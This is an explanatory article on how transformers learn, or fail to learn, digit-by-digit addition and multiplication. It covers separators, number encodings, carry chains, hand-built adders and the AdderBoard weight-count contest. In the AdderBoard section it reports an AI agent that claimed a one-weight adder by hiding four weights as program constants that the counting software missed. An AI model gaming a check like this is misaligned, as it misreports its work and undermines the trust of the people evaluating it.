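Spaces between digits may give a network somewhere to keep the carry, though they don't show which column each digit belongs to. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained transformers with 4.8 million weights to multiply two four-digit numbers without intermediate steps. They padded the numbers with zeros and wrote them in the usual order, highest digit first. When they put a space between neighbouring digits, so that 0123 became 0 1 2 3, and made each space its own token, three training runs reached 89, 80 and 78 percent exact match. Without the spaces, accuracy was 1 percent.

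A transformer predicts each token from the position just before it. When an answer is written without spaces between its digits, the position that represents one digit must also be used to predict the next. Adding spaces lets the model predict each digit from a position that has no digit to represent.

Satariyan and colleagues found the carry in the internal values at these spaces. For a given answer digit, the values formed a ring, and the angle around it gave the size of the carry, which in multiplication could be as large as 30. To check whether the model used the carry, they took pairs of problems in which a column's partial products had the same sum but the incoming carry was 5 in one and 10 in the other, and copied the values at the space from the first problem into the second. In 84 percent of cases, copying the values after the fifth of the model's six layers changed the digit to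 the one that a carry of 5 would give. The test worked less well for some other columns because the model kept the carry at a neighbouring space and moved it late in the calculation.

Most of the model's remaining errors were in the two middle digits, which depend on the most partial products, and almost all the errors were off by one. When values are arranged on a ring, a slightly wrong angle gives a neighbouring value, much as a noisy carry does in Qwen3-4B's addition.

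The researchers trained only one model without spaces, so that result could partly reflect an unlucky run. They also haven't shown why the spaces help. The extra positions may let the network do more computation, or make the digits easier to align. Extra separators did not help GPT-3.5 when its digits were grouped from the left, but that model had not been trained on numbers in this format.

### Feeding in the value

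A more radical change is to stop using digits and give the network each number's value in a single token. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this.

The simplest method, xVal, has one learned list of numbers that stands for "a number" and multiplies that list by the number's value. Layers inside a transformer rescale their inputs, which would destroy very large or very small values, so xVal first scales every number to fit the range from −5 to 5. This loses precision. If the largest number is 1,000,000, then 999,999 becomes 4.999995, and the 16-bit formats that many models use round that to 5. In Kreitner and colleagues' tests, xVal did badly on every task.

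FoNE represents a number by waves with periods such as 10, 100 and 1,000, much like those researchers found inside GPT-J, so addition needs no carrying and the network can read the digits of the answer from the waves in one pass. Multiplication has no such shortcut. The tens digit of 47 × 36 depends on 4 × 6, on 7 × 3 and on the carry from 7 × 6, so the network must recover the digits from the waves, multiply them, add up the columns and turn the result back into waves. Kreitner and colleagues prove that any correct method must do equivalent work. Taking logarithms first would turn multiplication into addition, but it would make ordinary addition hard. Kreitner and colleagues tried to combine the two representations and failed. In their experiments, FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division.

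Kreitner and colleagues' own method, BitTokens, gives the network the 64 bits of the floating-point format that processors use. Small language models with BitTokens were nearly perfect at comparing, adding, multiplying and dividing numbers with up to 15 significant digits, and their performance on ordinary text didn't suffer. But floating point represents some very large whole numbers identically, so the network can't tell them apart. The network also has to produce the whole result in one pass, so it did worse than digit-by-digit models at averaging a list, which takes several operations. BitTokens also represents 7, 07 and 7.0 identically, which would be a problem for text such as phone numbers and product codes. Kreitner and colleagues haven't tested the method in a large model or fully worked out how such a model would recognise numbers in text and write them in the right format.

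### What a general model can use

Most of these gains come from small models that do little except arithmetic. A general model has to read prices, dates and computer code as people write them, with the highest digit first and no padding or labels. McLeish and colleagues did not test Abacus embeddings on ordinary language.

Developers would probably have to make such changes before training begins. Yang and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already trained, and trained it further on number problems. In the usual format this helped a lot on many tasks, and the model caught up with GPT-4o on some. Also changing its tokenizer, position scheme or number format disrupted what it had already learned, and no combination matched the unmodified model.

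Changing how numbers are split into tokens is the easiest improvement to adopt, but it can't remove most of the errors on long sums. Adding commas made a large difference to the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on numbers of up to nine digits. But Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 already use one token per digit, and their accuracy still fell as the numbers grew longer. Large models can also do well without a special format. Satariyan and colleagues needed spaces in the numbers to reach 89 percent accuracy on four-digit products, while GPT-5.5 got 98.5 percent right with its reasoning switched off.

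Length remains a problem even for the specialised models. Cho and colleagues counted a length as solved when the median accuracy passed 95 percent, which can leave almost one sum in 20 wrong.

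## Why does training on examples not lead to the school method?

Padding, labels and spaces help a network line up the digits, but it still has to learn from examples what to do with those digits. Examples can cover only a small part of the possible problems. The 9,000 four-digit numbers make 81 million ordered pairs to multiply, and two recent experiments on these problems used 80,800 and one million examples. For 12-digit numbers there are about 8 × 10²³ pairs.

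Memorising therefore works only for short numbers. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), Shen, Bubeck and colleagues trained a network with 124 million weights on 300,000 products of numbers with one to five digits, written in the usual order. It got 99 percent of two-digit products right, 67 percent of three-digit ones, 8 percent of four-digit ones and 1 percent of five-digit ones. For the smallest sizes, the training set held more than a tenth of all possible problems, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the network had learned a rule or just memorised the examples.

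A pupil needs far fewer examples than a network, but a teacher also shows the pupil the steps. A network trained only on answers can learn any rule that fits nearly all of them.

### Long carry chains are rare

One such rule for addition is a shortcut that carries into a column only if the digits in the next column to the right add up to 10 or more. This works for 252 + 163 = 415. For 257 + 145 it gives 302 instead of 402, because the tens digits add up to 9 and reach 10 only with the carry from the ones.

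The shortcut fails only when the next column's digits add up to 9 and that column receives a carry. A tenth of all digit pairs add up to 9, and about half the columns in a long random sum receive a carry, so the shortcut gets about 5 percent of digits wrong. Looking two columns ahead reduces this to 0.5 percent, and three columns to 0.05 percent. Each extra column of lookahead corrects only a tenth as many mistakes as the one before, because the chance that *k* neighbouring columns all add up to 9 is 0.1ᵏ. A network that looks four columns ahead gets about one digit in 20,000 wrong on random sums, so training on them does little to make it look further.

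Some general language models seem to look only one column ahead when working out a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tested pretrained models, including Gemma and Mistral, on three-digit sums with different carry patterns. The models were usually right when the next column determined the carry, and often wrong when they had to look two or more columns ahead.

*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports that only about 8 in 10,000 random five-digit sums contain a carry chain four columns long, and that even among 50-digit sums, 99.8 percent contain no longer chain. Networks trained on sums of up to five digits became much less accurate as these chains grew longer. Runs of ordinary carries, as in 777 + 777, did little harm, because each column produces its own carry regardless of the columns to its right.

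Random test sums rarely contain long carry chains either, so accuracy on them hides this weakness. The remedy is to change the mix of training sums. The same researchers trained three networks on 100,000 sums each and tested them on 40-digit sums. One network trained on random sums, one on sums with all chain lengths equally common, and one on an even mixture of the two. The network trained on the mixture did best for most chain lengths. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) also describes a tiny addition model that needed extra training examples with many carries.

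### Why the middle digits of a product are hardest

In multiplication the difficulty is there in every problem. Number the columns from 0 on the right, and call the digits of the two operands *a*₀, *a*₁, … and *b*₀, *b*₁, …. Column *k* collects every partial product whose digit positions add up to *k*, plus the carry from the column before:

running sumₖ = (sum of all *a*ᵢ × *b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*) + carryₖ₋₁

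As on paper, the last digit of the running sum goes into the answer and the rest is the carry. For 4,786 × 3,957 = 18,938,202:

| Column | Partial products | Their sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6×7 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| 1 | 6×5, 8×7 | 86 | 4 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 6×9, 8×5, 7×7 | 143 | 9 | 152 | 2 |
| 3 | 6×3, 8×9, 7×5, 4×7 | 153 | 15 | 168 | 8 |
| 4 | 8×3, 7×9, 4×5 | 107 | 16 | 123 | 3 |
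| 5 | 7×3, 4×9 | 57 | 12 | 69 | 9 |
| 6 | 4×3 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 partial products, and an eighth holds only a carry. The first and last digits are easy to get without the whole calculation. The final 2 comes from 6 × 7 alone, and rounding the problem to 4,800 × 4,000 gives 19.2 million, which has the right first digit. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that Llama 2 does something similar, treating 592 × 392 as 600 × 400.

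Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, measured how much the operands' end digits reveal. They used relative information gain, the share of the uncertainty about an answer digit that disappears once certain operand digits are known:

relative information gain = (H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)) / H(*Y*)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, *Y* is the answer digit, and *X* is the set of known operand digits. The operands' last digits determine the last digit of the product, and their first digits give much information about its first digit. The tested models had learned both patterns.

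There is no such clue for the middle digits, and a partly correct calculation earns almost nothing. Suppose a network already has the right carry into column 3 but uses only some of the column's four partial products. Products of two digits end in 0 more often than in any other digit, so its best guess is that each missing product ends in 0. For random digits, its accuracy would then be:

| Partial products used | Chance of the right digit |
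|---|---|
| None | 10.7% |
| One | 11.6% |
| Two | 14.5% |
| Three | 27% |
| All four | 100% |

The first three products together add about 16 percentage points, and the fourth adds 73. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no signal until most of the calculation is in place. Parity is hard to learn for the same reason.

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) provides evidence that such faint signals matter. One task was Rule 90, which updates a row of 0s and 1s. Each new cell is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, so knowing only one neighbour doesn't help predict the result. Small transformers learned the rule more slowly once the training set grew beyond a certain size. Small samples contain accidental correlations between single inputs and the output, and these fade as the sample grows. Adding such correlations to the training data made the networks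 learn the rule sooner, even though the test data contained none. In three-digit multiplication, extra examples sped up learning at first and then made little difference.

The pattern also appears in the accuracy of individual digits. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer network on five-digit products in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, an earlier paper by the group that studied reversed answers. The network always got the last digit right and usually the first, but it got the six middle digits right only 9.5 to 13.4 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing. Satariyan and colleagues found that their networks learned the outermost digits of four-digit products first and then worked inwards. When the digits were written without spaces, the middle positions never improved. A network that is right half the time has therefore learned some columns and still fails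 at others.

### Two identical networks, one taught the steps

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two networks of the same design on the same 80,800 four-digit products. Each had two layers with four attention heads, and they wrote all numbers with the lowest digit first. The first network saw only problems and answers. It got about 1 percent of products right, although about 81 percent of its digits were correct. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 did not help, and a network with 12 layers did no better.

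The second network started training on worked solutions, which for 12 × 34 contain the rows 48 and 360 and their total, 408. In a method called implicit chain of thought, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working after each pass through the data, until only the problem and the answer were left. After 13 passes, the network got all 1,000 test problems right without written steps. Two layers are therefore enough to represent four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training on these examples doesn't find the weights.

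Bai and colleagues then examined how the successful network works. In its first layer, each attention head attends mainly to one digit from each operand, and the network stores information about their product at the current position in the text. These partial products accumulate as the network reads the second operand. When it writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the products needed. For column 2 these are *a*₂*b*₀, *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂, along with the products from lower columns that determine the carry.

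The other network had not learned these connections. Changing a single operand digit did not change its scores for the middle answer digits as it should have. Simple probes could also read the running sum much more accurately from the successful network.

With ordinary training, the model learned columns 0, 1 and 7 almost at once and column 2 somewhat later, but it never learned columns 3 to 6. Once those four columns were the only source of error, training changed the weights only to reduce that error, yet it stopped falling. Bai and colleagues call this a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves.

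To test this diagnosis, they trained a new network without any worked solutions but gave it a second target. Besides predicting each answer digit, two of its attention heads had to let a simple linear formula predict the column's running sum. The training objective became

total loss = loss on the answer tokens + λ × average squared error in the running sums

where λ sets the weight of the second target. Accuracy rose to 99 percent. The reason is probably that a running sum, unlike its last digit, rewards partial progress. Each additional partial product brings the estimate closer to the true value, so there is a slope for gradient descent to follow.

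Both successful methods put part of the school method into the training. The deleted steps were rows of long multiplication, and the extra target was a quantity only someone who knows the procedure would think of. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this target is specific to the task.

### Does a network have to be told?

The University of Chicago's news article about the research, *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, says that a model without a way to store and retrieve intermediate results stays stuck however long it trains and however large it is. This claim goes beyond what the experiments showed, since they included only one larger network. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a model with two billion weights that reached 95 percent after further training.

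Other researchers have also succeeded without showing a network any steps. Shen and colleagues padded all numbers to the same length and wrote the digits of the product in reverse. For multiplying two five-digit numbers, padding alone raised accuracy from 1 to 59 percent and reversal alone raised it only to 2 percent, but the two together raised it to 100 percent. The training set contained less than 0.0002 percent of all pairs of five-digit numbers. When trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, the network was at least 99 percent accurate at multiplying 12-digit numbers and 84 percent accurate at multiplying 15-digit ones. Results were poor when they extended the range to 20 digits.

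Qiu and colleagues found that easy examples were essential. A deeper network got 1.6 percent of five-digit products right, and 8.7 percent when the answers were written in reverse. Accuracy reached 99.9 percent only after they also added more problems in which one operand had a single non-zero digit. In these problems each column contains just one partial product, so the network can learn the single-digit products separately before combining them. Too many easy examples made the results worse.

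*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) rejects the idea that multiplication is hard because distant digits affect each other. When multiplication is done on paper, each step uses only neighbouring digits. Wei arranged all the partial products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with 321 weights to update each cell repeatedly from the cells around it. After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Transformers learned the single update perfectly in the same grid but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

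Wei shows that the difficulty depends on the layout and the type of network, but this network had to learn only one local rule. The designer supplied the rest of the algorithm. The grid already contains the partial products, the network was trained on the correct next state at each step, and the program rounds every cell to a whole number after each update, much as a logic gate restores a voltage.

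### Familiar pieces or a general method?

Dziri and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from GPT-3, a large general model. They trained it further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering nearly all pairs of numbers up to certain sizes, such as three digits by three. It was almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Training on full written solutions gave the same result. They also continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, hoping for the delayed improvement known as grokking, but the result did not change. This extended training cost $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for written solutions.

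To explain this, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph. For 7 × 49, the graph links 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28 to the carry of 6, the sum 34 and the answer 343. They counted how often each part of a test problem's graph had appeared in training. Parts of the problems that the model got right had appeared more often than parts of those it got wrong. The researchers concluded that transformers combine familiar pieces of calculations instead of applying a general procedure. In products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3 percent of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one error, so the written steps did not always lead to the answer.

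The graph evidence shows only a correlation. Pieces with few steps are both more common in training and easier to calculate, so a model that had learned an unreliable general method could produce the same pattern. Dziri and colleagues could not look inside GPT-3, and they acknowledge that their budget limited the amount of training. GPT-3 also splits numbers into tokens irregularly, which makes any column method harder to learn.

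They also argue from theory that errors must accumulate, using much the same formula that Bie and colleagues later used for close carries. A 56-step calculation would succeed 57 percent of the time if each step failed 1 percent of the time, but 99.4 percent of the time if each step failed 0.01 percent of the time. We can therefore conclude little about a particular model from this argument until someone measures its error rate per step.

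The size of each step also matters. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a small model that wrote all six partial products of 983 × 43 correctly. It then had to add them in a single step and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

### Numbers longer than any in training

GPT-3's failure on larger products is a failure of length generalization, the ability to solve problems longer than any in training. A network that had learned the school method could add 20-digit numbers after training on 10-digit ones. Memorised answers and shortcuts that depend on a particular length don't work on these longer problems. The 12-digit products of Shen and colleagues are not examples of length generalization, because the training set included numbers of that length.

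Zhou and colleagues, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, propose a rule for predicting when it succeeds. They use RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. Each line of a program fits into at most one layer. Programs can't contain loops or branches, and they can compare positions in the text or move one position along, but can't do other arithmetic with them. According to the conjecture, a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold:

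1. One transformer with fixed weights can do the task for inputs of every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can do it too.
3. The training examples are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails elsewhere.

The conjecture fits the experiments well. In one task, a network had to count from one number to another, so that given 2 and 5 it would write 2, 3, 4, 5. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it was nearly perfect on sequences of 100. Networks could also sort inputs longer than those in training and find their most common item. On ordinary addition and parity, which have no known short program, they did no better than chance when inputs were only five tokens longer than in training.

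Addition breaks the rules of RASP-L in two ways. The network has to calculate positions to find matching digits, and it has to write the answer from left to right although carries move from right to left. Labeling the digits with letters solves the first problem, and writing the answer in reverse solves the second. With both changes, networks handled longer sums than those in training, even with the longest possible carry chains, as in 381 + 619 = 1,000. With labels alone, they handled longer random sums but failed on the longest carry chains.

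The third condition matters here because a program that looks only a few columns ahead fits nearly all random sums. Zhou and colleagues therefore first chose a length for the carry chain, with every length equally likely, and then a random sum containing a chain of that length. After this training, networks could add longer numbers with digits in the usual order, including sums with long chains. This contradicts the strongest reading of *Faith and Fate*, that transformers can't acquire a systematic method at all. But accuracy was not perfect at every length, and the researchers don't expect it to be. They also don't claim that the trained weights resemble the RASP-L program.

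Later work has turned the conjecture into theorems about a related language, C-RASP. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that transformers generalise to longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) points out that such guarantees assume an idealised form of learning, and that in practice transformers tend to fail at longer lengths on tasks without a C-RASP program. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a procedure for deciding whether a regular language, meaning a set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, has a C-RASP program. The procedure's predictions matched the experiments.

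The 2024 framework places outside its class a task closely related to carrying: deciding whether a string ends in a *b* followed by any number of *e*s. If *b* stands for a column that creates a carry, *e* for one that passes it on, and any other letter for one that stops it, the task is to decide whether a carry arrives. A transformer that writes the leading digit first has to do this within one forward pass, so the theory does not guarantee that it will succeed on chains of every length.

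Another approach is to build the missing loop into the network. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that transformers running the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems, are more accurate on longer inputs than ordinary transformers.

### From small networks to general models

Most of these experiments used small networks trained on one task. They show that ordinary training can get stuck on multiplication even though suitable weights exist, and that the right format, examples or extra targets can overcome this. The University of Chicago article *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* presents the work of Bai and colleagues as insight into how transformers learn in general, but that is an inference from networks of 2 and 12 layers.

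Some evidence from general models supports this explanation. The pretrained models that look only one column ahead behave as expected after training on ordinary sums. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the last digit of a product wrong, it tended to write an even digit, and three-quarters of all products end in an even digit. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that large models rely on rough rules because their training data never required them to learn a systematic carry.

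Qiu and colleagues point out that general models train on internet text, which contains little arithmetic, and usually go through it only once or twice. Shen and colleagues' network went through its examples 300 times. But developers can add as many sums and worked solutions as they like, and they rarely publish what they use. GPT-5.5 multiplies four-digit numbers almost perfectly without written steps, so whatever stopped Bai and colleagues' first network does not stop every transformer. Without knowing how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, outsiders cannot say whether scale or well-chosen examples made the difference.

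## Can a neural network be exact at all?

Trained models make arithmetic mistakes, but the way neural networks compute doesn't make these mistakes unavoidable. Someone who knows an algorithm for addition can choose weights that carry it out exactly.

### An adder built from network parts

The operations of a feed-forward layer are enough to build a full adder, which handles one column of a binary sum. Write r(*x*) for the step that replaces negative values with zero, so r(3) = 3 and r(−3) = 0. Let *t* be the number of 1s among the column's two digits and its incoming carry. Then

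carry out = r(*t* − 1) − r(*t* − 2)

sum bit = *t* − 2 × carry out

For *t* = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the carry is 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the sum bit is 0, 1, 0 and 1, matching the full adder's table. A network with one copy per column, each passing its carry to the next, can add binary numbers of any length its designer chooses. Rounding can't introduce errors, because every value inside the network is a small whole number that floating point stores exactly.

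In *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) proved a general version of this. They give a small exact network for each of about two dozen basic operations, including AND, OR, addition and multiplication, and then replace each gate of a circuit with the matching network. On a digital computer, the resulting network gives the same output as the circuit for every input, even when a number overflows. It has roughly as many neurons as the circuit has gates. For addition, the network's depth and width grow at most in proportion to the length of the numbers, and for multiplication, at most in proportion to the square of that length.

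They also proved that for any function on fixed-precision numbers, however irregular, some network computes it exactly. But that construction stores a separate answer for every possible input, which for two 32-bit numbers means 2⁶⁴ answers. Both theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not how training could find them.

### A transformer that keeps a running total

A language model receives the digits in a row and has to produce the answer one token at a time. Litzenberger (2026), in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, chose weights by hand for a two-layer transformer that works this way. The transformer reads and writes text such as 7650676663+0149460439=07800137102, with the most significant digit first and zeros as padding. It turns the digits into a single running total and reads the answer off that total, without carrying from column to column.

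To do this, the network needs the place value of each digit. Litzenberger used a position scheme called ALiBi, which lowers an attention score in proportion to the distance between two positions. Because softmax is exponential, a slope of log 10 makes attention fall tenfold with every step. Each digit attends to the marker in front of its number, which is the start of the text or the plus sign, with a weight proportional to 1/10 for the first digit, 1/100 for the second, and so on. Apart from a constant factor, these are the place values from left to right. Padding puts the markers exactly 11 positions apart, so Litzenberger could choose their values to make the place values start again with each new number.

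Ordinary softmax would spoil this because it divides by the total of all the scores, which also shrinks with distance. Litzenberger used a variant that adds 1 to the total, and set the scores so low that the new total stays almost exactly 1.

The second layer adds up the digits, each already multiplied by its place value. One attention head weights all positions so far equally, and since attention can only average, the result is the total divided by the number of positions. The network divides the numbers it will compare with the total by the same factor, so the factor cancels out. Digits already written after the equals sign count as negative, which leaves only the part of the sum still to be written.

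Finally, the network scores the ten possible digits. For each one, it adds a half, multiplies by the place value and measures how far the result is from the amount left. The closest digit wins. With three-digit numbers, 478 + 356 would go like this:

| Column | Left to write | Closest candidate | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 834 | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 834 | 8.5 × 100 = 850 | 8 |
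| Tens | 34 | 3.5 × 10 = 35 | 3 |
| Ones | 4 | 3.5 and 4.5 are equally close | 4 |

In the ones column there is nothing left over to separate the candidates, so Litzenberger had to make the network round up there.

The running total can have 11 digits, and the network has to hold all of them in one internal value. The 32-bit format keeps only about seven. Near 7.8 billion, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 512 apart, so the network would store 7,800,137,102 as 7,800,137,216. Litzenberger therefore used 64-bit numbers, known as double precision, which keep about 16 digits. This design would also fail on numbers much longer than that.

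Litzenberger doubts that training could find these weights. The network's output scores are so large that training would probably be unstable, and hardly anyone trains in double precision.

### The AdderBoard contest

Litzenberger's adder was an entry in the AdderBoard contest. The contest began when the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train as small a transformer as they could to add ten-digit numbers. Anthropic's Claude Code produced one with 6,080 weights, and OpenAI's Codex produced one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then invited others to make smaller ones.

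An entry must contain at least one attention layer and write the answer one token at a time. The program around the network must be generic enough to work unchanged with different weights for a different task. It can't use a loop that lines up the digits or stores the carry, because then the program would be doing the addition. The network must get at least 99 percent of 10,000 random sums right. The checking program also runs ten edge cases, such as the longest carry chains. The passing entry with the fewest weights wins. A weight used in several places counts once, and fixed waves that encode position don't count.

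Papailiopoulos ranks hand-set and trained weights separately, since a hand-set entry shows only that a transformer can represent addition. In April 2026 the smallest hand-set entry had 10 weights and the smallest trained one had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026), which lists Anthropic's model as a co-author, describes a trained adder with 57. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported that an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 had designed an adder with five weights in eight minutes.

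| Adder | How the weights were chosen | Weights | Accuracy on the contest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first model | Training | 6,080 | 100% |
| Codex's first model | Training | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Smallest trained entry, April 2026 | Training | 62 | 100% |
| MicroAdder | Training | 57 | 100% |
| Litzenberger's | By hand | 36 | 100% |
| Smallest hand-set entry, April 2026 | By hand | 10 | 100% |
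| Ganesan's | By an AI agent | 5 | 100% |

The lowest totals depend on what counts as a weight. Litzenberger's network has 95 nonzero weights, or 36 excluding those that only copy a value. One version of the code, *TinyAdder*, reaches 9 by counting repeated values once and generating the digits with a standard function, which Litzenberger admits is pushing the rules. Ganesan gives the previous record as 6 weights, marked as disputed, or 10 under a strict count.

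Ganesan's own system soon ran into the same problem. After two and a half minutes, the next agent reported an adder with one weight. It had moved the other four weights into the program as constants, which the counting software didn't include. A stricter count brought the total back to five.

The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest, but its parameter count also includes weights that stay fixed during training and other numbers stored with the model, according to *About the Addition Competition*. MicroAdder's count of 57 leaves out ten fixed numbers (four that describe its position waves and six zeros), so its total could be higher under Paradigm's rule.

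Even a strict count of weights leaves out what designers build into a network's structure. Ganesan's five-weight adder aligns the digits of the two operands with a position wave whose period the designer set to 11. Matching digits are 11 places apart in the contest's format, so the wave has the same value at both and attention can pair them.

### Teaching a tiny adder to carry

MicroAdder shows what training needs to find such a solution. Its network has one layer and writes the answer lowest digit first. It places the embeddings of the ten digits along an arc of a circle, which takes three weights instead of 20, and it uses one block of ten weights for three purposes. In training, exact-match accuracy stays near zero for tens of thousands of steps, then jumps above 90 percent within a few thousand.

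Whether the jump happened used to depend on luck. With 75 weights, only about one training run in ten succeeded. Sums like 9,999,999,999 + 1 rarely occur at random, so Zarechnev had filled 30 percent of the training set with examples that have many carries, and removed them once the network got 90 percent of digits right. Accuracy then fell, the examples came back, accuracy rose, and the cycle repeated.

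The new recipe starts with 80 percent carry-heavy sums and lowers that share on a fixed schedule. All three runs of a 74-weight version trained this way succeeded. At the old success rate, that would happen about once in a thousand times, so the recipe almost certainly helps. But three runs can't show that it always works, because a method that succeeds 40 percent of the time would also succeed three times in a row about once in 16 tries.

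In the training schedule for the 57-weight version, given in evindor's *MicroAdder* code repository, the share of carry-heavy sums falls from 80 percent to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. Training ends at step 60,000, after about five minutes. Zarechnev lists only one random starting point known to work for this version and describes the write-up as a weekend project.

Zarechnev and Claude compare their trained adder, which has 57 weights, with hand-set adders of 36 to 40 weights and conclude that training needs about 1.4 times as many weights as setting them by hand. The 10-weight entry has since raised that ratio to almost six. They suggest that part of the difference arises because a trained network uses a soft threshold to approximate the sharp one at which a carry occurs, and this takes more weights.

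### What 10,000 correct sums prove

MicroAdder got all 10,010 test sums right. A network that got 3 in 10,000 random sums wrong would pass 10,000 random tests about 5 percent of the time, so a perfect score shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate on random sums is below about 3 in 10,000. There are 10²⁰ possible pairs of operands, so a network with an error rate just under that limit would still get nearly 3 × 10¹⁶ of them wrong.

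Long carry chains are a likely source of undetected errors. A carry has to pass through six columns in a row in about two of every million random ten-digit sums. If a network failed only on those sums, 10,000 random tests would miss the fault 98 percent of the time. The contest's ten edge cases would probably catch it, but only because a person who understands carrying chose them.

A pass mark of 99 percent allows even more error. Ziming Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (February 2026) sketches a network that uses only three neighbouring columns, with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. It would fail when three carries follow one another but still get about 99.5 percent of random sums right. Liu calls this "somewhat hacking the 99% target".

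Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, measured how often faults survive testing. They trained small transformers to decide whether a proposed binary sum was correct, and gave them the correct carries and other intermediate values during training. Each network then had to pass two checks without a mistake. Each check covered up to 20,000 pairs of operands, and tested each pair with its correct sum and with every version of that sum that had one wrong bit. The researchers then tested 150 networks of each size on a quarter of all possible operand pairs, which they had kept out of training.

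| Length of the operands | Networks that still made errors | Median number of errors among these |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

The ten faulty networks at 10 bits had no errors in common, so no single test sum could expose more than one of them. A tester would have to draw 3,010,601 random examples from the held-out set to have a 95 percent chance of finding all ten. That is about 96 percent of the set, so sampling takes almost as much work as checking every case.

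Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also proved that the number of examples needed to rule out every network of a certain design that gets the function wrong can grow exponentially with the length of the input. This can happen when the design has just one more attention head and six more internal values than it needs. The spare head can detect one particular pattern in the input and force a wrong answer there, while the network stays correct everywhere else. There is one such faulty network for each pattern, and each test example exposes at most one of them. A 34-bit operand, long enough for any ten-digit number, has about 17 billion possible patterns.

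This is a worst-case result, because it includes networks that training might never produce. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the networks gradient descent typically finds are easier to certify in practice, but their own trained networks suggest certification remains hard.

Chip designers also have too many possible inputs to test, so they prove that the structure of a circuit is correct. A trained network has no such design, so anyone who wants a proof must first work out which algorithm its weights implement.

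### Early attempts to learn the whole algorithm

Researchers have tried for years to make networks learn procedures that work on inputs of any length. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reviews this history before presenting its own method.

The Neural GPU, a neural network that Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced in 2015, was one of the most successful early systems. It repeatedly applies the same small update to a grid of values, using more updates for longer problems. The network had 10,368 weights and learned from about 200,000 binary problems with operands of up to 20 bits. In tests on random 2,000-bit numbers, it added and multiplied without an error.

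A year later, Eric Price, Wojciech Zaremba and Sutskever found that the Neural GPU failed on long carries and on very regular inputs, such as numbers made of one repeated digit. According to Papazov and colleagues, it was reliable on such inputs only up to 20 bits at most for addition and 8 bits for multiplication. Its success also varied with the random starting weights.

Other researchers changed the operations inside the network. In 2018 Andrew Trask and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the neural arithmetic logic unit, a layer that takes numbers as values rather than as digits. Its formula pushes each weight towards −1, 0 or 1, so that the output tends to be a plain sum or difference of the inputs. For multiplication, the layer adds logarithms. The design helped networks handle numbers larger than those in training, but the weights may only come close to −1, 0 or 1. With a weight of 0.9999,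 an input of 1,000,000 contributes 999,900. Later researchers found the units hard to train, particularly for multiplication.

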